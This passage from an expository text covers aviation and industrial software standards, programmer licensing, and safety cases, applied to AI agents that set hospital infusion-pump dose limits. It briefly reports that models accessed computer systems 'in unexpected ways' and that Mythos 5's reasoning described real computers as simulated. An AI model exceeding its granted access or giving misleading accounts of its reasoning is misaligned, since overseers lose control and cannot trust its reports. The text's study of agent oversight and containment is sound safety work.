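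DO-178C, published in 2011, applies to aircraft software. Each piece of software has a level that depends on the worst effect its failure could contribute to, and each level has a list of objectives. One objective is that every requirement can be traced to the code that implements it. For some objectives, someone other than the author has to do the checking.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing independent checking | What the tests must cover |
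|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Every condition, shown to affect its decision |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 | Every decision, in both directions |
| C | Major, such as injuries or a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No set share of the code |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

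The hospital's release check permits release only if five conditions all hold. Testing every combination would take 32 (2⁵) tests, but level A coverage takes six. All five conditions hold in one test, and a different condition fails in each of the other five. If the program ignored missing units, the test with a missing unit would expose the error.

None of this establishes how often the software will fail. DO-178C warns readers not to treat a software level as a failure rate. IEC 61508 is easier to misread because it lists techniques and a range of probabilities under the same level, although nobody has shown that software built with the level 3 techniques fails less than once in 1,000 demands. At the highest levels, testing can't establish the failure rate either, for the reasons Butler and Finelli gave.

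Leveson objected to "integrity levels" in 1992, before IEC 61508 existed. She thought they were usually reliability levels under another name, and that a very reliable system can still be dangerous. An unreliable system can also be fairly safe, such as a lift that often fails to move. She also complained that standards required techniques nobody had properly evaluated, that manufacturers might feel no duty to do more than a standard asked, and that companies with something to sell sometimes dominated the drafting.

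Airliners have an excellent safety record under DO-178C and its predecessors, which is some evidence that the process works. But aviation also has backup systems, trained crews and independent accident investigators, so we can't tell from the record how much the software standard contributed. Such a process can also miss flaws in the requirements themselves. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. The software was following its requirements, which allowed it to rely on a single sensor.

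### Could an agent meet them?

An agent would be a poor component of a safety function. Developers could trace the harness's code to its requirements and test every decision in it, but they can't do this for the model, because it has no separate part that handles, for example, units. Complete test coverage of the harness would show almost nothing about how the model reads a smudged page. IEC 61508 also advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at safety integrity level 2 and above. That advice was written for older kinds of AI, but an agent's developer would still need a good argument for ignoring it.

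Keeping the agent out of the safety function is much easier. Leveson praised the Canadian utility Ontario Hydro for a reactor shutdown system that was backed by hardware devices and had only about 6,000 lines of very simple code, which people could analyse by several methods. The hospital's release check could be even smaller. Developers could build it to a strict standard without holding the agents that prepare the table to any standard, as long as those agents can't alter or bypass the check.

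Both standards also have rules for tools, such as compilers and test programs. Under DO-178C, a developer has to qualify a tool if it replaces or reduces a required step and nobody verifies its output. Qualifying a tool that writes flight code at level A takes nearly as much work as developing the flight code. If people verify the output as thoroughly as they would a programmer's work, the developer doesn't have to qualify the tool. A company could therefore let agents write level A software today and then meet all 71 objectives in the ordinary way.

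This would move most of the work from writing to checking, and the company would soon want agents to do the checking too. A reviewer agent that replaced a required review would have to be qualified as a verification tool. Its developers would have to state which errors it finds and show that it finds them, which they can't yet do for a model that misses some errors unpredictably. It's also unclear whether a reviewer and a writer running on the same model would count as independent, since DO-178C was written with two people in mind.

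The hospital's agents produce a table of figures rather than software. The aviation standard DO-178C requires developers to verify such data separately, even if the program that reads it is correct. The standard does not bind hospitals, but this rule suits them well, because a pump running a correct program is still dangerous if one of its limits is wrong.

Agents may also weaken the case for process evidence. People who wrote a hazard analysis or a test plan by hand usually learned something about the system by doing so. An agent can produce all the documents for an audit in an afternoon, with every requirement linked to a test, without anyone having thought about the hazards. Assessors will have to rely less on whether a document exists and more on questioning someone who understands it.

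### What exists for agents in late 2026

Most of the finished work on agents is on interface standards. The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol, introduced in 2025, carries messages between agents. Such standards can help with safety in a limited way. The hospital can require every request to its table editor to include the unit, but a request with the wrong unit still goes through.

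The Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation set up in December 2025, looks after the Model Context Protocol. It also publishes advice on reliability, including Jones's *How to Build Reliable AI Agent Systems for Production* (2026). Advice like this could become the basis of a process standard, but it isn't one yet, because an assessor can't fail a developer for not following an article.

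The US National Institute of Standards and Technology began an initiative on agent standards in early 2026. It focuses on security, how agents identify themselves, and how agents from different suppliers work together. These topics mostly concern interfaces and processes. A hospital could use such standards to confirm that a message came from its own reviewer agent, but the message could still be wrong.

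European law comes closest to setting product requirements. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust enough for their purpose, to keep logs, and to allow human oversight. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for turning these broad duties into detailed standards, some for the product and others for the supplier's process for managing quality and risk. A company that follows a standard the EU has formally adopted for this purpose is legally presumed to meet the duties that standard covers. People can still disagree about what "accurate enough" means for dose limits until someone sets a number.

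The White House Accord of September 2026 is a process standard for companies that develop models. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post) that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. They also promised to have "minimum internal standards" for their controls by 31 January 2027. Among other things, the controls should ensure that models don't access computer systems "in unexpected ways", as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did this year. The companies aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review compliance by the same January date.

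The Accord is voluntary. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that it is supposed to be "morally binding" and might lead to federal legislation. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Given the order of the other deadlines, they may also start a month before the standards they are supposed to check against exist. Each company has its own standards.

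Two people who work for auditing firms have asked for rules about auditors. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of one firm asks who audits the AI auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from cheaper firms that don't do the work properly. The argument is sound, although both firms could gain business from such rules. If a company can choose any auditor and any standard, a clean report may show only that it chose a lenient auditor or an easy standard. The Accord applies to model makers, so an auditor could approve everything at the hospital's supplier without looking at the hospital's prompts, permissions or release check.

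None of this covers the qualifications of the people who build these systems. Nobody needs a licence to build a system of agents that sets dose limits, although the pharmacist who approves the table of limits needs one.

### The dispute over licensing

Programmers have argued since the 1990s about whether they should need a licence to practise. David Parnas argued in *An Unconsummated Marriage* (1997) that most programmers lacked the education their work required. His example was the year-2000 problem. People had known since the late 1960s how to write programs so that the space for dates was easy to change, but thousands of programmers ignored the technique. Parnas recalled that incompetent people had once designed bridges and steam engines too, and that many governments had responded by licensing engineers.

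Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998 and asked two professional societies, the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, to help with an examination. The ACM's council called licensing premature in May 1999. In June 2000 it withdrew from the joint committee working on the profession's future because it thought the committee had become too closely tied to licensing. The council feared that the public would take a licence as a promise of reliable software, and held that knowledge in the field was too immature for anyone to make that promise.

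Knight and Leveson chaired an ACM task force that unanimously opposed licensing software engineers. *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (Knight and Leveson, 2002) gives the task force's reasons. Candidates would have to pass a general engineering examination that included chemistry and thermodynamics. The specialist examination had to be multiple-choice because candidates had challenged subjective marking in court, and Knight and Leveson doubted that a multiple-choice test could measure skill in safety-critical software. Updating an examination typically took three years, and in most states a licence lasted for life.

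Knight and Leveson's more serious objection was that a licence would protect hardly anyone. Nearly every state exempted engineers who worked for a company, so the law would not cover most people who wrote safety-critical software. In 2001 only about 10% of electrical engineers had a licence, compared with about 40% of civil engineers. An IEEE committee was trying to write down the essential knowledge of software engineering, but had deliberately left out the knowledge needed for safety-critical systems. Knight and Leveson also expected licensed programmers to face malpractice suits, in which juries and insurers might decide what good practice was.

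Parnas accepts part of this. In *A Profession in Waiting* (Parnas, 2021), he argues that attempts to agree on a body of knowledge for software will fail, because it is enormous and much of it goes out of date within a few years. He would instead test what developers can do with a small number of lasting principles. He also insists on laws that reserve certain work for licensed people, since without them any progress on licensing is "almost inconsequential". One advantage he claims is that licensed engineers have to put public safety before an employer's profit, so a licensed programmer who thinks that trusting one sensor is dangerous would have a professional duty to object.

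For a while the supporters of licensing seemed to be winning. Laplante's *Safe and secure software systems* forecast that at least ten states would require licences for some software engineers by 2013. A national examination began that year. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) lists the Texas licensing board and the IEEE Computer Society among the bodies that developed it. But only 81 people took it in its first five sittings, and 19 registered for the one in April 2018. NCEES, the council that runs the American engineering examinations, stopped offering it after April 2019.

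Most programmers could get the same jobs without taking the examination, so they had little reason to spend a day on it. The low numbers therefore don't show that the examination was bad or that licensed developers would write worse software. Both Parnas and his opponents could have predicted the low numbers, because they agreed that existing law required hardly any programmers to hold a licence. The United States never tried the system Parnas wanted, in which only licence holders could approve certain kinds of software.

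### Who answers for the agents

The ACM's argument is stronger for agents than it was for software. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about a thousandfold during one three-year revision of an examination. A rule about methods could go out of date just as quickly. Suppose a standard written this year required every team of agents to include a reviewer agent. A hospital could comply by using a reviewer that runs on the same model as the workers. That reviewer would miss many of the workers' worst mistakes, but the hospital might see no reason to pay for anything better.

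Early rules can also have drawbacks even when the danger they address is real. Leveson describes British regulations of the 1890s that required more insulation on electrical equipment than necessary. Critics blamed them for high prices and for Britain's slow adoption of electricity. Many British engineers replied that the rules prevented fires and injuries, and that Americans had developed faster but with accidents so common that they were part of the system.

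But waiting for mature knowledge also leaves responsibility unclear. If a patient dies because a limit was ten times too high, the supplier can point out that its terms told customers to check the model's output. The developer can blame the model, the committee can blame the developer, and everyone can blame the pharmacist who clicked "approve". The agents can't lose a licence or pay damages. Knight and Leveson noted in 2002 that American courts had consistently refused to treat bad programming as malpractice because programmers were not a licensed profession.

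The hospital can avoid much of this conflict by specifying required results and responsibilities now and leaving the methods open. A rule that no table reaches a pump without a named pharmacist's approval of that exact version will still make sense when today's arrangements of agents are forgotten, but a rule to use one coordinator and three workers may not. Leveson proposed something similar in 1992: standards with general criteria for acceptable methods, used by people who were competent and personally responsible for choosing among them.

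Construction law offers a useful model for assigning responsibility. As Knight and Leveson explain, when a building's design needs official approval, only the person who authorises it has to be licensed, however many others worked on it. The same rule could apply to work done by agents, since it doesn't depend on the other contributors being people. It would be unfair, though, to make someone sign for work they cannot judge. They would be in the same position as the steam engine operators, who took the blame for boilers they did not understand.

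### What a person who signs must be able to inspect

Nobody can read everything that a team of agents produces. In *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers*, Aleti, Hoda and colleagues (2026) argue that people should instead inspect the evidence for relying on the output. A reviewer would see which requirement each piece of work serves, the main decisions and the reasons for them, and what the agent assumed or was unsure about. Review would also continue after release, with agents monitoring how the system behaves.

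The proposal is sensible but untested, and it has a weakness. Aleti and colleagues write that trustworthiness depends partly on what a system "chooses to reveal". After this year's incidents, what a system reveals is a poor basis for signing for its work. Mythos 5's written reasoning repeatedly described real computers as simulated, so a summary based on it would have falsely reassured its reader. Someone who signs for agents' work needs evidence the agents did not select. The hospital can get most of this evidence from ordinary software and its own tests.

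| What to inspect | Where it comes from | A reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The rules in the release check | The committee and the developer | Someone changed a rule without the committee's approval |
| Each new limit beside the old one and the committee's figure | A conventional program | A figure has no source page |
| The agents' error rate on documents with known answers | The hospital's own tests | The model or the prompts have changed since the tests |
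| Questions the agents raised and assumptions they made | The agents' messages, as the harness recorded them | A question has no answer |
| The procedure for restoring the old table | A rehearsal on a few pumps | Nobody has tried it |

Having the evidence on a screen isn't enough. Leveson mentions an airline, famous for its good maintenance programme, that introduced software to advise its mechanics. Maintenance got worse because the staff came to depend on the computer's decisions and stopped taking responsibility. It improved again when the airline changed the software to give only information, and only when asked. Leveson also warns that people who confirm data by pressing a key, and rarely find a mistake, get into the habit of pressing it several times in a row without looking.

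The pharmacist's screen should therefore show the figures before the reviewer agent's verdict, and the hospital should allow enough time to read them. At two minutes for each of thirty limits, the check takes an hour, which is still far less than the two or three days the whole job might take by hand. The pharmacist also needs the authority to refuse approval without proving that a limit is wrong, because otherwise a manager who wants the table today can turn the approval into a formality.

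Even with an hour and a good screen, the pharmacist can judge only part of the system. A pharmacist knows whether 5 milligrams an hour is a reasonable limit for morphine, but probably not whether a worker agent has a hidden route to the live table. An engineer can check for that route but probably can't judge the limit. The hospital therefore needs a pharmacist to sign for the medical content of each table and an engineer to sign for the system that produced it. The engineer should sign again whenever the model, the tools or the permissions change.

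## The safety case: deciding when trust is justified

The pharmacist and the engineer who sign for the hospital's agents have to decide how far to trust them. Trust here means relying on a system for a stated use because the evidence justifies it. The evidence may justify trusting the agents to draft a table of dose limits that other people and programs will check, but not to load the table into the pumps.

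A pharmacist's confidence is not enough to justify trust, because a well-written summary can raise it without making any limit more accurate. Wide use is also weak evidence, because a thousand hospitals could use the same agents without checking the limits those agents release. Past success is better evidence, but only for conditions like those the system has already operated under.

Safety engineers use a safety case to set out the reasons for relying on a system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and makers of railways, cars and military aircraft now write them too.

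### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case starts from a claim that somebody could prove wrong, such as "the worker agents cannot change the live table." "The agents are safe" is too vague. The evidence might be a list of every tool the workers have. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim: agents can act only through their tools, and none of these tools can write to the table. This relies on the assumption that the list is complete. A trace in which a worker reached the table through a command line left off the list would be counter-evidence.

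A checklist leaves out the argument for why its items justify trust. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) notes that standards essentially specify what evidence to produce. DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, does not explain the reasons for its objectives, so a developer who wants to use a new method has trouble showing that it serves the same purpose. Rushby accepts that the standard has an excellent record but doubts how far that record applies to new kinds of systems. Agents have no such record. A hospital could tick a box marked "a second agent reviewed the table" even if the second agent could not notice the first one's mistakes.

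### The Nimrod and the danger of arguing for safety

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking or overflowing fuel had touched a very hot pipe, a danger that dated from design changes decades earlier. The aircraft's manufacturers had finished a £400,000 safety case for it the year before.

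*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his explanation that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Preparing the safety case became a "tick-box" exercise. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave added that 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, had never been properly addressed. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base had taken no part in preparing the safety case, and few of them knew it existed.

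Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to write short documents themselves, with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and to call them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft were safe. He still considered the method "invaluable". The British military continues to use safety cases, and its manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, has a chapter on the mistakes he found.

Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25, thinks safety cases encourage such mistakes. Her 2011 paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, examines them as arguments for why a system is safe. Her best-known objection, which *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises, is that they invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. If the hospital asks a developer to argue that the reviewer agent works, the developer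 will probably collect the errors it caught. Asking how a wrong limit could get past the reviewer may lead the developer to think of smudged pages instead.

Peter Wilkinson, who helped regulate North Sea oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people, accepts the point about bias but answers in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that a competent regulator has to challenge every case rigorously. He also disputes Leveson's statement that offshore oil and some other industries with safety cases had much higher accident rates, saying that she gave no source and that North Sea data do not support it. Although he had helped build the system he was defending, he concedes that hardly any rigorous studies show whether safety cases work. Major accidents are rare, and a safety case is only one of many influences on them.

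Leveson has also suggested that a regulator who reads the applicant's argument may adopt the applicant's way of thinking. In *NYTimes* (2014), a mailing-list discussion of a newspaper article, Ladkin asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from the same bias. The question is fair, but it doesn't show that those engineers are free of the bias. Even Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who reject some criticisms of safety cases, find the one about confirmation bias credible.

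### Assurance 2.0

A regulator usually sees a safety case only after its writers have committed to a design. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) therefore want the writers to look for objections, which they call defeaters, at every step. One kind of defeater contradicts a claim, as a trace of an agent editing the live table would. The other kind weakens the evidence without showing that the claim is false, as would a finding that the hospital tested a different model.

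The authors must record each defeater and then either show that it is mistaken or change the system or the argument to deal with it. If they can do neither, they must examine the remaining doubt and decide whether to accept it. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest writing a counter-case, a full argument that the system is unsafe, so that someone has the job of looking for flaws in the safety case.

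They also ask how well evidence distinguishes a claim from its opposite. If e is the evidence and c the claim, one measure they discuss is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

where P(e | c) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. The result is close to 1 for evidence that would hardly ever appear if the claim were false, and 0 for evidence that is equally likely either way. In their example, engineers have validated the program that judges test results, but only against the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed since then, that work is no evidence about the changed parts. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer rough judgements such as "low" and "high" to invented probabilities.

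A thorough search can still miss an important objection, and the method does not settle how much evidence is enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied the method to a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. One claim in the case was that monitoring would detect every new kind of attack within a day. To finish the exercise, the paper had to assume that the doubt about this claim was minor. It also left practitioners to choose the thresholds, so a developer who wants to release a product could choose one that allows the release.

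### Safety cases for advanced AI

Since 2024, AI researchers have been adapting safety cases to the most capable models. Britain's AI Security Institute set up a research programme on them and published sketches, including an argument that a model lacks the ability to help with serious cyberattacks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote safety cases into their safety policies, and Anthropic published three sketches of parts of a case for a more dangerous class of model. Developers also regularly publish system cards, which describe a new model's risks and what the developer did about them. System cards contain much of the evidence a safety case needs, but a safety case must also argue that the evidence is sufficient.

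Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, object mainly that most of this work concerns the decision to release a finished model. Aircraft engineers base a safety case on decisions made throughout the design as well as test results, and they keep reviewing it for as long as the aircraft is in service. An AI developer would similarly have to explain how its choice of training data and methods reduced each danger, instead of reporting only that testers found nothing alarming.

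Some safety cases also present evidence without arguing why it is enough. One does this for the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". An influential early framework covers only catastrophes, which it defines as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. One patient's death from a wrong dose limit would fall far below that threshold. Even a perfect safety case from the hospital's supplier might therefore not cover the pumps, so the hospital has to write its own.

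Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that some of the researchers they criticise briefly discuss development and monitoring. Their own example, a diagram about deceptive models and weapons of mass destruction, takes its evidence from published research on various systems, so it illustrates how to organise a case but can't show that any particular model is safe. They also report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. They reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to gather evidence about risks throughout development. That is true of a good safety case, but the people who wrote the one for the Nimrod could have given the same reply.

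### A case for the infusion pumps

Suppose the hospital claims that no released dose limit is wrong, and argues that the reviewer agent would have caught any mistake. Its evidence is that the agents produced correct tables from 300 old documents. Even if the new documents resemble the old ones, this evidence supports only the claim that fewer than about 1% of tables are wrong.

A clean report from the reviewer is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the reviewer passes 99% of correct limits and catches 99% of randomly planted errors. Bloomfield and Rushby's measure for a clean report is then 0.98. But a reviewer running on the same model as the workers might repeat half of their mistakes on smudged figures, which would lower the measure to about 0.33. If the reviewer always misread a smudge the same way the workers did, its report would provide no evidence about that limit. The case fails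 because the reviewer is least useful against the workers' most likely errors.

The hospital can build a better case by giving the final decision to a small conventional program. Pharmacists approve a range for the upper limit for each drug and patient group. For morphine in adults, the range might be 4 to 12 milligrams an hour, where the correct limit is 5. The agents can only propose a limit. The program rejects any proposal outside the range, and nothing else can write to the live table. Engineers who did not write the program verify it with a proof that holds whatever the agents propose.

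| Part of the case | Relying on the reviewer agent | Relying on the small program |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | No released limit is wrong | No update can move a limit outside its approved range |
| Argument | The reviewer would notice any mistake | Every update goes through the program, which rejects values outside the range |
| Evidence | 300 correct tables | The proof, an inspection of permissions, and tests on real pumps |
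| Main assumptions | New documents resemble old ones, and the model stays the same | The ranges are right, and the pumps use the table the program released |
| Counter-evidence to look for | Mistakes that both agents make | A maintenance account that can edit the table directly |

The new claim is weaker, but the hospital can support it. The program also limits the damage an agent can do. If an agent confuses micrograms with milligrams and proposes a morphine limit of 5,000, the program rejects it. The highest limit the program could accept is 12 milligrams an hour, so the alarm still sounds if a nurse types 50 instead of 5.0, or enters ten times any intended dose above 1.2. The proof remains valid when the supplier replaces the model.

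The largest remaining doubt is that an agent could propose a wrong limit within the approved range. If it proposes 9 instead of 5, the program accepts the limit, and a nurse who types 8 by mistake gets no alarm. The release check would catch the wrong limit unless the committee, or the person who confirmed its figures, had made the same error.

The ranges could also be wrong or out of date. If they are too narrow, staff may try to bypass the program. The program can't detect that a ward has received stronger bags of morphine, that a nurse has connected a pump to the wrong patient, or that nurses routinely override its alarms. The nurses would know about the overrides, which is a good reason to involve them in writing the safety case.

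The hospital can judge doubts like these by a test from British safety law, which requires the person responsible to reduce a risk until reducing it further would take grossly more money, time or effort than it is worth. A second pharmacist could confirm thirty figures in about an hour, so the hospital should arrange this before accepting the risk of a misread figure. It should also name the person who accepts each remaining doubt, and reopen the safety case after a near miss or a change of pumps, bags or permissions.

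### When no attainable evidence is enough

In June 1985 David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the US government on software for President Reagan's proposed defence against nuclear missiles. Reagan wanted to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Parnas argued in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985) that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the software this required.

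Parnas had spent years on software for military aircraft and had no general objection to military work. He argued that every usual source of evidence would be missing. The programmers would not know how enemy missiles and decoys behaved, so they could not write a specification they trusted. People could prove small programs correct, but nothing close to this size. Nobody could test the whole system under realistic conditions. Large programs become reliable because users find errors and programmers correct them, sometimes on board a ship, but a nuclear attack would be over too quickly for that. He wrote that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded", though he did not claim that the software would certainly fail.

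Others thought he had dismissed an idea before anyone had developed it. "There are other opinions," Charles Seitz, another panel member, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*. In December the panel, known as the Eastport Study Group, published *Summer Study 1985* (1985), which concluded that the industry could develop the necessary technology within several years, provided that the government designed the whole defence around what software could do. One of the panel's members, Richard Lipton, had helped write the 1979 attack on program verification.

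The panel proposed groups of satellites that could fight mostly on their own. Close coordination would improve performance by only about 20% in some cases, and would make the system much harder to test. With loosely connected groups, engineers could test a few and infer how the rest would perform. The panel compared this with America's nuclear missiles, which nobody had tested all at once either. If one type of missile hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners assumed that about 80% of those missiles would hit their targets in a war.

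Parnas and the panel were partly defending different claims. Parnas was judging a shield that people could rely on. The panel did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect, but thought they would be useful if they made an attacker less certain of success. Evidence from separate parts might support that weaker claim. But the panel's inference requires the groups to fail independently, and groups running the same software could all make the same mistake about a new decoy. Parnas had the better argument about the shield the president had asked for.

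The hospital is in a much better position, because it can test its program on real pumps, correct mistakes between updates, and go back to preparing tables by hand. A company that wanted agents to run a power grid alone through its first major cyberattack would face most of Parnas's difficulties. It could run simulations, but an attacker would look for something the simulations had left out. The company might still justify a smaller claim, for example that agents can recommend actions to human operators while independent equipment prevents dangerous ones. If it can't support any useful claim, it should not put the agents in charge.
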